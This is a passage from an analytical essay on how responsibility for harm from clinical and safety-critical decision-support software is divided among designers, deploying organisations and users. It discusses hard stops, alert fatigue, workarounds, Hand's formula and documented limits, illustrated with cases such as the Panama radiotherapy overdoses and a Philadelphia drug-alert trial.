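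Warnings on a screen are harder to place in the ranking, because protective measures and information can be difficult to tell apart. BSI counts alarms as protective measures. But the Johner Institute's *Risk minimization*, a guide from a consultancy for device makers, classes a pop-up warning about two prescribed drugs that reinforce each other as information, along with the manual and the training course. A designer who replaces a hard stop with a pop-up may have moved the safeguard from the top of the ranking to the bottom, even though both are features of the software.

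The order allows manufacturers to rely on information, and the Johner Institute warns against reading it as a ban. According to BSI, a manufacturer that can't practicably reduce a risk any further may weigh it against the benefits of the device. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must modify the device, restrict its intended use (by excluding vulnerable patients, for instance) or abandon it. A careful process can thus legitimately end in a documented limit, but documenting a limit is a poor substitute for that process. A manufacturer that documents a limit must still consider what happens when people foreseeably cross it.

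Manufacturers must also check that a safety measure creates no new risks. Multidata's own hard stop, the limit of four blocks, created a new risk. A designer who blocks an action that users have good reason to want should ask what those users will do instead.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists of law reach a similar conclusion by considering costs. They aim to minimise the combined cost of injuries and precautions against them, as Harvard's *Legal Theory* explains in its notes on law and economics. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls the most important book on the theory of accident law in fifty years. On this view, the duty to prevent a harm should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost.

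A related test settles whether somebody should have taken a particular precaution. It comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a summary for law students, gives the facts. In January 1944 a towing company tried to move a barge and accidentally set it adrift, while the barge owner's employee, who should have been watching it, was ashore. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden $B$ is less than the probability of the harm $P$ times the loss $L$:

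$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose, for example, that 500 hospitals use a planning program with a fault that gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident costing $2 million. The expected loss is $2,000 a year for each hospital and $1 million a year for all of them. An input check that prevents 95 per cent of these accidents would cost the designer $50,000 to write and test, and would save $950,000 in its first year. A single hospital that commissioned the same check would pay $50,000 to avoid a loss of less than $2,000 a year.

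The hospitals could recalculate every plan by hand instead. At three minutes per plan and $30 an hour, recalculating 1,000 plans a year takes 50 hours and costs a hospital $1,500. If the recalculation catches every such error, it passes Hand's test too, because $1,500 is less than the expected loss of $2,000. But it costs the 500 hospitals $750,000 every year, compared with a one-time cost of $50,000 for the designer. With the input check in place, the expected loss from this fault drops to $100 per hospital, so the recalculation is worth its cost only if it also catches other errors, as it does in radiotherapy.

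Which party is the cheapest avoider depends on the error. If somebody has typed in the wrong age for a patient, the doctor in the room can notice far more easily than a programmer in another country. The calculation also requires a price for deaths and injuries, and an estimate of $P$. A single hospital cannot estimate $P$, because it may go decades without such an accident. A designer that keeps and studies the complaints it receives can estimate it much better. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* gives the same two reasons, information and control, for placing strict liability on a polluting factory. It adds that fear of liability can make firms spend too much on safety and pass the cost on to their customers.

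### Adding a human reviewer to an input check

A designer might accept all this and still argue that a human review will catch whatever the program misses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users enter 1,000 cases outside a documented limit. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of them leaves 400. An input check that stops 95 per cent leaves 50. If the hospital uses both and they fail independently, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of those 50 as well, and 20 remain:

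$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.95) \times (1 - 0.60) = 20$$

Independence here means that a case the input check misses is no harder for the reviewer than any other case. That is often false. Suppose 900 of the cases are obvious and 100 look normal. The input check stops all the obvious cases and half of the others, 950 in total. Working alone, the reviewer would catch 590 of the obvious cases and 10 of those that look normal, 600 in total. The overall catch rates are the same as before, but every case that passes the input check now looks normal. The reviewer catches only one in ten of these, so 45 remain instead of 20.

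Catch rates may also change when people know about the other safeguard. A reviewer who trusts the input check may look less closely, and if she then catches only 30 per cent of the cases that get past it, 35 remain. In Panama the two people who signed each chart relied on the same printout, so the second signature gave almost no extra protection against a wrong treatment time.

With an input check, 50 cases would remain even if the reviewer caught nothing, far fewer than the 400 that get past a reviewer when there is no such check. The case for the input check therefore does not depend on independence, although a designer's promise that human review will close the remaining gap does. However, an input check such as Multidata's filter stops only the kinds of error it was written to stop, while a hand calculation is not limited in this way.

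### Interfaces that weaken a user's sense of responsibility

Designers may influence both what a user can see and how responsible she feels. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people psychologically from the consequences of their decisions. Users may come to treat the computer as an authority or a teammate, and feel that it made the decision.

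Two of her cases come from the US military. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away. Investigators found no fault in the hardware or software, but the display did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. The controllers had to calculate this in their heads or on paper from readings taken at different times, in the middle of a battle. In the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training on a very complex system.

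Both cases are good evidence that a poor display can cause trained people to fail under pressure. They are weaker evidence for a moral buffer, since Cummings does not show that either crew felt less accountable. Her example of APACHE, a score that hospitals use to judge whether further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile, is more relevant to that claim. Its designers meant it for consultation only, and it predicts outcomes better for groups than for individuals. Cummings fears that overworked staff could let its recommendation become the default and tell themselves that the computer had decided to end life support. The fear is plausible, but she gives no data on how often this happens. The most direct evidence she cites comes from interviews with 29 computer science students, who tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors.

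One experiment described in Cummings's paper supports holding users responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. They missed fewer problems and followed bad advice less often than the other participants. Accountability can therefore help users, at least when they have other information to check against. Cummings thinks accountability will mostly have to come from management, and she suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people in groups tend to put in less effort. A hospital that responds to an accident by requiring a third signature may get less care from all three people.

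### The moral crumple zone

Cummings worries that operators feel too little responsibility, whereas Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that others assign them too much. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to a failure in a highly automated system may similarly take the blame for it despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

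Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose until the wings lost lift, a condition called a stall. Lowering the nose would have saved the aircraft. But at very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish found that American news outlets led with the pilots' confusion, and she cites a typical report that mentioned the known fault only in its second half.

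She traces part of the problem to certification. US rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame. A documented limit can have the same effect. If a system only has to work within its limits to count as working correctly, every accident outside them is by definition the user's error, however easy the limit was to miss.

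Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She also does not claim that every operator becomes a scapegoat. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiries had already established the fault, and partly because the technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients felt pain. By contrast, the physicists in Panama could have found the error with a few minutes of arithmetic. They had more control than the term "crumple zone" suggests, but hardly enough to justify charging them alone.

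### What the deploying organisation controls

The deploying organisation decides how many patients a physicist plans for in a day, who receives training, whether anyone tests the system locally, and whether staff write down a change in procedure. The designer can't set the physicist's workload, and usually the physicist can't either. The organisation's decisions also affect the designer, because careful instructions don't help staff who never receive them.

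Local testing matters because many manufacturers' tests concentrate on ordinary situations in which the tool performs well, as Nystrom (2020) observes in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*. He advises hospital risk managers to simulate realistic clinical work and look for when, how and where the tool could fail, so that they can prepare for misuse and report problems to the designer. He also wants hospitals to choose a tool for the work it has to support rather than for its advertised features. Hospitals can also prevent some harms more easily than anyone else can. The hospital in Panama would have needed only a few hours to write a procedure for entering blocks, and the outside auditors would then have known which method to test.

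The organisation may instead choose the cheapest option and have a professional approve the output at the end of the process. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, warn that AI companies which rely on this risk turning clinicians into "liability sinks", who take on liability for earlier decisions that other people made and the clinicians could not control. Their team watched British clinicians use mock AI tools in simulated consultations with actors playing patients. Both the clinicians and the actors expected the clinician to be held liable whatever happened. A court might decide otherwise, but a doctor who expects to take the blame for a tool has a good reason to switch it off.

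The organisation's responsibility also has limits. A hospital can't inspect code that the supplier keeps secret, and a small one may have nobody who can run a simulation. A hospital can answer for using a system without testing it locally, but not for a fault that the designer knew about and did not disclose.

### Mapping the responsibilities before an accident

If all three parties have duties, somebody must work out who has which. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues at the University of York propose doing this with diagrams. Each diagram is built from statements that an actor is responsible, in a certain sense, for an occurrence. The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The senses are a role (a task or obligation), causation, legal liability and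 moral responsibility, by which the researchers mean that others may fairly ask the actor to justify what it did. Moral responsibility in this sense does not imply blame, because the actor may have a good justification. An AI system can be responsible only as a cause, since it cannot justify anything.

The analyst first draws the planned roles and tasks, then asks what would follow if a task were, for example, "late", "insufficient" or "incorrect". Safety engineers have long used such guidewords for machinery. Ryan and colleagues apply them to people and institutions, including regulators and data suppliers.

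They tried the method on a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car with Uber's self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle. The software kept changing its classification of her and lost track of her path each time, so it warned the safety driver late. The driver was distracted and intervened too late. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no criminal liability for Uber. The York diagram includes both her failure to watch the road and Uber's failures to analyse the risks sufficiently and monitor her attention. Uber's omissions made it more likely that a distracted driver would be the last safeguard.

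Their other example assigns responsibility in advance, for a system that predicts whether a patient with diabetes is at high or low risk of complications within six months. The training data held about twenty times as many records from patients in less deprived areas as from those in more deprived ones. About 15 per cent of the values were missing for the more deprived group, against 5 per cent for the other. No single clinic caused this, and nobody had gathered the records to train an AI. The team therefore added the task of compensating for the bias and assigned it to the developer, who has the skills for it. The clinician should learn what risk remains, so that she can question a prediction for a patient from a deprived area.

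This is more useful than a general statement that everybody shares responsibility, because it gives a specific party a specific task. But the clinician in the example could still be liable for a wrong prediction, and the added warning would make it harder for her to plead ignorance. The method does not measure how much each failure contributed to the harm, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried it on a real safety case in industry.

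### Unforeseen uses and careless users

The EU regulation requires designers to foresee only misuse that is reasonably foreseeable. And a designer can often block a mistake without having imagined it. Multidata could have defined what shapes a block can have and rejected all others, without anyone foreseeing that a physicist would trace a double loop. This works where valid input can be clearly defined, but less well for a risk score. A program can refuse a patient under 18, but there is no simple rule for recognising every adult whom the training data represented badly.

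Hand's test applies to each party separately, so it covers careless users too. In his own case, the owner of the sunken barge had failed to take the precaution at issue. A physicist who skips three minutes of arithmetic can fail the test, and so can a hospital that allows no time for the arithmetic or a designer that ignores complaints. The EU regulation also lets manufacturers take account of their users' education, so a designer may count on a physicist to multiply five numbers.

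### Small developers and many hands

The cost to small firms is a more serious difficulty. The European Commission (2025) has proposed simplifying the EU's device rules because it believes their weaknesses hold back small manufacturers and innovation, and in turn harm patients. It reports that small and medium-sized firms make up around 90 per cent of Europe's medical technology industry, and that most have fewer than 50 employees.

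If the firm behind the invented planning program had five customers instead of 500, the $50,000 input check would prevent losses of only $9,500 a year and would take more than five years to pay for itself. Hand calculations at the five hospitals would cost a total of $7,500 a year, so they would be the cheaper precaution for the first six years. The duty to check might then reasonably move to the hospitals, provided the firm told them plainly what its program does not catch. Being small would not excuse the firm from telling them, because their patients face the same danger as patients anywhere else. Size is also a weaker reason for skipping the many checks that cost far less than $50,000.

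Responsibility shared among so many parties may belong to nobody, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. When dozens of people contribute to an outcome, some of the guilty escape blame and some of the innocent receive it. One remedy is to assign precautions in advance instead of dividing blame afterwards. The designer rejects impossible input and investigates complaints, the hospital writes the procedure and provides the time, and the physicist does the calculation. Each then answers for its own task and cannot use another's failure as an excuse. This works only if each task has an owner with the authority to carry it out. In the York diagram of the Tempe crash, no individual's name appears beside Uber's risk analysis.

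## The assumption that users are idiots, and what it does to software

Before designers can divide work between a program and its user, they need some idea of what the user is like. A common assumption among programmers is that users are idiots. People say this as a joke, as a complaint, and sometimes as serious advice, and they can mean different things by it.

Some people who call users idiots are contemptuous of them and think they lack the sense to decide for themselves. A designer who thinks this takes decisions away from users, for instance by fixing a value that a doctor might have good reason to change. Others mean only that anyone, however clever, will sometimes slip, forget or misunderstand, and designers who think this add checks that catch slips and ways of undoing them. Sometimes the phrase comes from a designer who had expected users to read the whole manual, remember it and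 apply it at the right moment. Such a designer sees no need for a check and writes a disclaimer instead, and real users then look like idiots because they don't do what the designer expected.

Designers can plan for inattentive users without despising them. In *Designing for People Who Have Better Things To Do With Their Lives*, published on his website Joel on Software in 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky lists three principles: users don't read, can't use the mouse and can't remember anything. Yet he denies that he thinks users are "dolts". He blames failed products such as Microsoft Bob on disrespect for users, and he finds it even more arrogant to expect people to adapt their thinking to a program because its makers think it clever. He suggests that designers test whether a program still works when they act a little stupid by ignoring the words on the screen, guessing and giving up quickly.

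Spolsky wrote about office software, and patients can fairly expect a hospital physicist to read more than someone opening a photograph does. But he also recalls an early rule of graphical interfaces that applies to experts too, that users shouldn't have to remember what the computer could remember. Documented limits often break this rule. If a limit concerns the number or shape of the objects a user has drawn, the program already has those objects in memory, but the user has to remember the limit from the manual.

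Even clever users make occasional slips, and across all of a designer's customers those slips are common. In *Replace User, Strike Any Key?*, a humorous column for programmers, Ignatchenko (2012) adds that a large enough group of users will try nearly every wrong sequence of actions, including those nobody thought of.

### Distrusted operators with the hardest tasks

Designers can hold a user in contempt and still picture her as an ideal expert. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this in automated factories and power plants. A designer who considers the operator unreliable tries to remove her from the process, though Bainbridge thought designers' own errors could be a major source of trouble. The designer also leaves the operator whatever tasks he could not automate, often with little support. She must take over when the plant behaves abnormally, a task that demands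 the most skill, even though automation has left her little recent practice.

Monitoring is particularly awkward because the company installs a computer to make certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time, so they can only ask whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge argued that this is "an impossible task" if human judgement was inadequate for the decision to begin with. She noticed a similar contradiction in training, where companies taught operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lacked.

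*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes the "Worker-as-Imagined", an imaginary employee who obeys most of the time and becomes creative when necessary. Multidata seems to have pictured its customers similarly. It warned in its press release of attempts to "fool" the system, but in its manual it relied on the same people to validate every result.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to decision support. Her operators had to judge a fast process while it ran, whereas a physicist planning radiotherapy has hours and can check the plan with a hand calculation that doesn't depend on the program. But her practical conclusion that "automatic systems should fail obviously" fits both settings. An operator has much more trouble with a controller that hides a growing fault by compensating for it than with a breakdown she can see.

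Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, described a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in one of its outer engines in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the imbalance until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman suggested that if the first officer had been flying by hand, he would probably have remarked that he was having to correct more and more, and somebody would have looked for the reason. On this view, the main fault was that the autopilot gave the crew no sign of how much it was correcting, since they might have coped with the engine if they had known about it earlier.

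The pilots could see the sign, because the autopilot worked by turning their own control wheel, but this did not help much in practice. In an informal simulator session based on another incident, in which an autopilot had masked a fuel leak, the second officer failed to notice the turned wheel even though he had read the report on that incident. This is only one person in one session, but it is a good counterexample to the idea that anyone who has read the documentation will recognise the problem when it arises.

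Norman concluded that designers should "assume the existence of error" and keep users continually informed. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this in general. He also warned against adding more alarms, because many devices with separate buzzers mainly irritate people. But he thought any competent computer scientist could write a check for a specific anomaly, and an outline that crosses itself is such an anomaly.

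### How organisations come to picture their users

A designer's idea of the user may come as much from the company as from the designer. In a well-known study published in 1991, the sociologist Steve Woolgar examined a computer company testing a new machine on users. As Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams recount, he argued that designers constrain users, which he called "configuring the user". The company decides who the user is and what she may do, and builds the machine accordingly. A user who acts differently then seems incompetent, though she may only be doing a job the company had not considered.

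Hyysalo and colleagues cite Woolgar's paper as a striking example of why their field should pay more attention to its methods, and they want researchers to link several studies together instead of relying on snapshots. *Reconfiguring the user*, based on observation of a development method that involves users throughout, adds that designers' own organisations and users shape them in turn. A programmer may think users are idiots because her firm has never let her watch them work.

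In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) showed how a low opinion of users can confirm itself. To find out why office staff broke password rules, they collected 139 answers to a web questionnaire, about half from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Security departments regarded users as "inherently insecure" and told them as little as possible, believing that knowledge of a safeguard helps attackers. But they also left users to invent their own passwords, which Adams and Sasse describe as a skilled design job, and rarely told them how to do it well. Users had to guess what was secure, and one employee thought his wife's maiden name would be fairly safe from strangers.

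When the departments demanded frequent password changes, staff numbered their passwords in series or wrote them down. Half of the respondents admitted to writing them down, and according to a footnote, the other half left the question blank. The departments saw this as carelessness and introduced stricter rules, which took more effort to follow and led to more evasion. One user borrowed colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong.

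These are self-reports, and Adams and Sasse did not test whether better-informed staff suffered fewer break-ins. But people behaved differently when they understood what the rule was for, which is hard to reconcile with contempt for users. At the construction company, where security was poor and the threats were easy to see, staff took exemplary care of their own passwords.

### An explanation that costs nothing

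Contempt for users can also save designers work. If a fault shows up only when somebody does something foolish, the designers can blame that person and leave the program as it is. Ignatchenko traces this habit to the origin of Murphy's law. Edward Murphy, an American engineer, blamed a technician for connecting his sensors the wrong way round, when Murphy could have used connectors that fit only one way. Ignatchenko accepts that a program's first version will always miss some user errors, but he insists that failing to handle them is still a bug that the developers must fix.

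A more polite version of the excuse is that professionals resist change. In Psychiatric Times' *What Designing AI Taught Me About Why Psychiatrists Ignore It* (2026), a psychiatry resident named Lam, who used to design AI tools for UN bodies, calls this explanation "commercially convenient", because asking what is wrong with the user costs nothing and protects the product. She had once admired a demonstration of a dashboard that flagged high-risk patients, but on the ward she watched a nurse with four deteriorating patients swipe the same kind of dashboard away without looking. Lam's description of psychiatrists as "accurate evaluators" of technology is just as sweeping and much more flattering, but her point about incentives does not depend on it.

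Multidata reportedly did not analyse its customers' complaints. That would fit an assumption that users are idiots, but nothing published shows that contempt for customers was the reason. The small firm may have been short of staff.

A better documented case comes from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, where a program checks each prescription before the pharmacy dispenses it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, describe a dosing error with a nasal spray that the program missed. Children aged 3 to 11 should receive one spray in each nostril, and adults two. The hospital's ordering software entered a default dose of 2, meaning two sprays per nostril. The checking program treated the 2 as the total for both nostrils, which is correct for a child. So when a doctor left the default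 in place for a child, the prescription was for double the correct dose, and no alert appeared.

In the first three months of 2024, the checking program flagged between two and four wrong doses of this spray a month. Pharmacists found the mismatch and corrected the rule in April, and in May the program flagged 3,022. The doctors should have noticed that the default was wrong for a child, but when doctors make the same mistake with the same default thousands of times, the default is a much more likely cause than carelessness. Judging by the year's totals, the program still flagged about 1,800 wrong doses a month from June to December, which suggests that the hospital had improved the check but not changed the default.

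### From fool-proofing to mistake-proofing

Japanese manufacturers once called simple safeguards against assembly errors *baka-yoke*, or fool-proofing. In the 1960s the industrial engineer Shigeo Shingo, who worked with Toyota and its suppliers, replaced the name with *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing, after a worker took offence at the implication that she was a fool. In his best-known example, workers assembling a switch sometimes left out one of its two springs. Shingo had them put two springs in a dish before starting each switch, so a spring left in the dish revealed the mistake.

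The dish works equally well however clever the worker is, so the change of name didn't affect how it worked. The new name could still matter to the factory, which needs its workers to report their slips to know where to put the next dish. People are less likely to report a slip to somebody who will call them fools for it.

Hollnagel and Dekker think that even the respectful version overlooks how most systems function only because people adapt to what the designers missed. Designers can never fully imagine the conditions of real work. Yet Hollnagel and Dekker argue that human factors, the branch of engineering that fits work and machines to people, has treated variation in how people work as a liability ever since its founders began comparing humans with machines. Its standard remedies, such as training, procedures and automation, aim to make people more uniform.

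In a 1996 study, Cook and Woods examined heart surgery teams with new monitoring equipment. The teams could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on the standard display, so before every operation technicians plugged in the cables, labelled and zeroed each channel, and set up a different screen, which the staff came to call the "normal" one. If the designer had locked the display to prevent tampering, the patients would have been worse off.

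This is a good argument against suppressing every departure from the instructions, but Hollnagel and Dekker state it too broadly. In Panama, variation in how staff traced the loops determined whether a dosing error was small or fatal, and it helped no patient. Hollnagel and Dekker want to keep variation within acceptable limits by understanding the work rather than imposing constraints, but it is hard to see how understanding alone would have kept crossed outlines out of the program.

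Their own analysis of machines supports a better answer, which is to reject any input the designer did not define. A machine can process only defined inputs. If a user enters something else, the machine may fail to recognise it, and do nothing or return to a default state. Or it may misinterpret the input and enter a state that nobody anticipated, which is much more dangerous. Rejecting undefined input protects users' freedom to adapt, because they learn at once that an adaptation has not worked.

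### A near-hard stop on two drugs

Blocking can also hurt people, and the best evidence comes from a randomised trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already telephoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept ordering them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) summarises the results of a stronger intervention.

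Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to the usual telephone calls or to an alert that stopped the order. According to the alert, the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician could get round the alert by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the second option only seven times. The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

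| | Near-hard stop | Telephone calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts (for the control group, orders that would have triggered one) | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 57% | 13.5% |

Strom and Schinnar report that clinicians who saw the alert were 88 per cent less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure refers to odds. The share of orders that clinicians repeated fell by about half, from 86.5 to 43 per cent, which is still a large effect for a message on a screen. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily.

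The hospital's ethics board was so sure the alert would work that it first questioned whether the researchers could ethically withhold it from the control group. After about six months, the board stopped the trial because of harm in the alert group. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The alerts had concerned 52 patients, so about one in thirteen got a drug they needed late or not at all. The researchers found no sign in the four patients' records of an infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

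The alert's wording may have contributed. A clinician ordering the antibiotic could read that an urgent need justified a call to the pharmacy. If the patient was already taking the antibiotic and needed warfarin, the instruction was to discontinue the antibiotic, and it did not repeat the opening sentence's exception for urgent need.

The trial shows that a sensible block with two ways round it can still keep necessary drugs from patients, and that its designers may not foresee this. It does not show that the near-hard stop did more harm than good. The researchers looked for harm from the alert but did not establish how much bleeding it had prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say the balance is unclear. They also give no count of similar delays among the control group's patients.

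### Alerts that people dismiss

Because blocking is risky, most hospitals rely on warnings that clinicians can dismiss. The Shanghai hospital uses three levels, and Tang and colleagues counted how many of the 123,914 prescriptions flagged in 2024 were stopped at each.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Never issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
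| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Reminders had almost no effect. The differences between the levels overstate the effect of the levels, because the hospital assigned different kinds of error to each. Tang and colleagues also did not track what happened to the patients. Doctors could usually get past a warning by entering a reason, and the hospital stopped only 3 per cent of the prescriptions for which they did so. If a pharmacist was online to review the reason but did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went through.

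High override rates are normal elsewhere too. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review that had not yet passed peer review, put the average for drug interaction alerts at 79.8 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. Careless doctors or useless alerts could produce such rates, so whether they support the view that users are idiots depends on how many of the overrides were mistakes. Estimates of the inappropriate share ran from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent, and only five of the 44 studies in the review looked at clinical outcomes.

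Some overrides are reasonable. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which users overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A good doctor might do any of these before changing a prescription, though picking a reason from a list does not prove that anyone acted on it.

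Clinicians can be quite discriminating when an alert is specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted the warning in 63 per cent of cases overall, but in 40 per cent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before. Subtracting the published counts gives 96 per cent for the other patients. A doctor who knows that a patient has tolerated a drug has a reason, though not always a sufficient one, to doubt the warning.

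Other alerts deserve to be ignored. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify patients' home medicines on admission to hospital, which also appeared when an outpatient clinician merely opened the record. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alarms also make dismissal a habit, so clinicians miss the alerts that matter. A designer who adds a warning as a precaution may therefore make clinicians more likely to miss the program's other warnings.

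### Workarounds

People often work around obstacles they can't dismiss. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* defines a workaround as a routine that users adopt in place of the one the system prescribes, to make up for what they see as the system's shortcomings. The definition excludes one-off mistakes. Workarounds tend to arise where goals conflict, a bottleneck holds up the work, and users have the opportunity to invent another way. The double loop in Panama met all three conditions, because a doctor wanted five blocks, the program accepted four, and a physicist could draw any outline she liked on the tablet.

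Not all workarounds are dangerous. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* discusses only some of the workarounds observed, because there were too many to cover. It rates the effects on safety, effectiveness and efficiency separately, as an increase, a decrease, negligible or undecided. It also records whether the consequences fell on the patient, the professional or the wider organisation. A routine that saves a doctor time may leave a colleague unable to find the information later.

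A persistent workaround shows designers where the program prevents people from doing something they believe they need to do. Designers who dismiss these users as idiots ignore that evidence, and simply blocking the workaround may lead users to adopt one that is harder to detect.

### When a program should block

A block prevents harm when the user was making a mistake and causes harm when the user was right. Let $p$ be the share of blocked actions that really are mistakes, $H$ the average harm that blocking one of them prevents, and $D$ the average harm from obstructing a legitimate action. Blocking is better than doing nothing if

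$$p \times H > (1 - p) \times D$$

If 95 of every 100 blocked orders are mistakes, blocking is worthwhile unless obstructing a legitimate order does more than 19 times as much harm as letting a mistaken one through. If only 40 are mistakes, blocking does net harm once that ratio exceeds two thirds. The trial in Philadelphia found four cases of harm from obstructing legitimate orders but did not measure the harm of letting mistaken ones through, so nobody can say whether the alert was worth having. Where a warning would already stop most of the mistakes, a block should be credited only with stopping the rest.

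A hard stop is justified when the program can recognise the error reliably, the error could do serious harm, and the blocked action is rarely a legitimate choice. Because the action is sometimes legitimate, users also need a way to override the stop, such as calling a pharmacist who can release the order. The override has to work at night and for every kind of exception. It should take more effort than complying, so that people don't use it routinely, but less effort than a workaround.

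Software is clearly justified in refusing a block outline that crosses itself. A program can detect the crossing by geometry, the resulting overdose can kill, and no real block has such an edge. A physicist who triggers the stop by accident loses a minute redrawing the shape, so she needs an explanation of the error but no way to override the stop.

A fifth block is different. The program can count blocks reliably, and rejecting the fifth was correct because the program could not calculate the resulting dose map. But the oncologist had a medical reason for wanting the block, so adding it was legitimate, and the program provided no safe way to do so.

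A better stop would have refused the dose map but still given the physicist a way to continue. Its message could have included an instruction to use the program's single-point calculation, which accepted more blocks, and to confirm the treatment time by hand. It could also have included a request to report the case to Multidata, which would then have known that its customers needed a fifth block.

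## Do professionals know a system's documented limits?

When a program cannot detect that a user has crossed a limit, the limit is usually stated only in the manual. Blaming a user who crosses it depends on the claim that she knew about it or should have. People tend to defend that claim by pointing out that the limit was documented.

But a limit reaches the user only after four steps, and each of them can fail:

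1. The designer finds out where the system stops being reliable.
2. The designer writes this down clearly enough for a user to apply it.
3. The person who uses the system reads it, or somebody teaches it to her.
4. She remembers it when a case comes up to which it applies.

The designer controls the first two steps. The deploying organisation has most influence over the third, through training and workload. The fourth depends on the user's memory and on whether anything on the screen reminds her. Saying that she should have read the manual is therefore a good answer only when the knowledge was lost at the third step.

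### Limits that nobody has measured

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns the most similar faces. *Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation of how American police use the software, reports that it performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs. But Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the newspaper that nobody has independently tested its accuracy in ordinary police work, where the image is often poor and an officer picks one face from a list. Without such tests, designers can warn detectives that a match may be wrong, but they cannot say how often the software is wrong with poor images, such as one of a masked man filmed from a bus.

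Something similar may be true of many medical devices. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is a census of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, and its main result is in its title. The researchers searched automatically for published outcome studies and followed links from FDA summaries to registered trials. That method misses unpublished tests, and a designer may know a device's error rate without having shown that patients live longer. So the figure is a poor guide to how many designers know their devices' accuracy. It is better evidence that, for nearly all of these devices, nobody has published findings that show which patients benefit.

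### What vendors write down

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, describes each of its prediction models in a short document called a model brief. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2022 review, compared 12 of these briefs with published guidelines on what such documents should contain. The models predicted outcomes such as sepsis, falls in hospital and missed appointments. Across the guidelines, the briefs supplied a median of 53 per cent of the recommended items.

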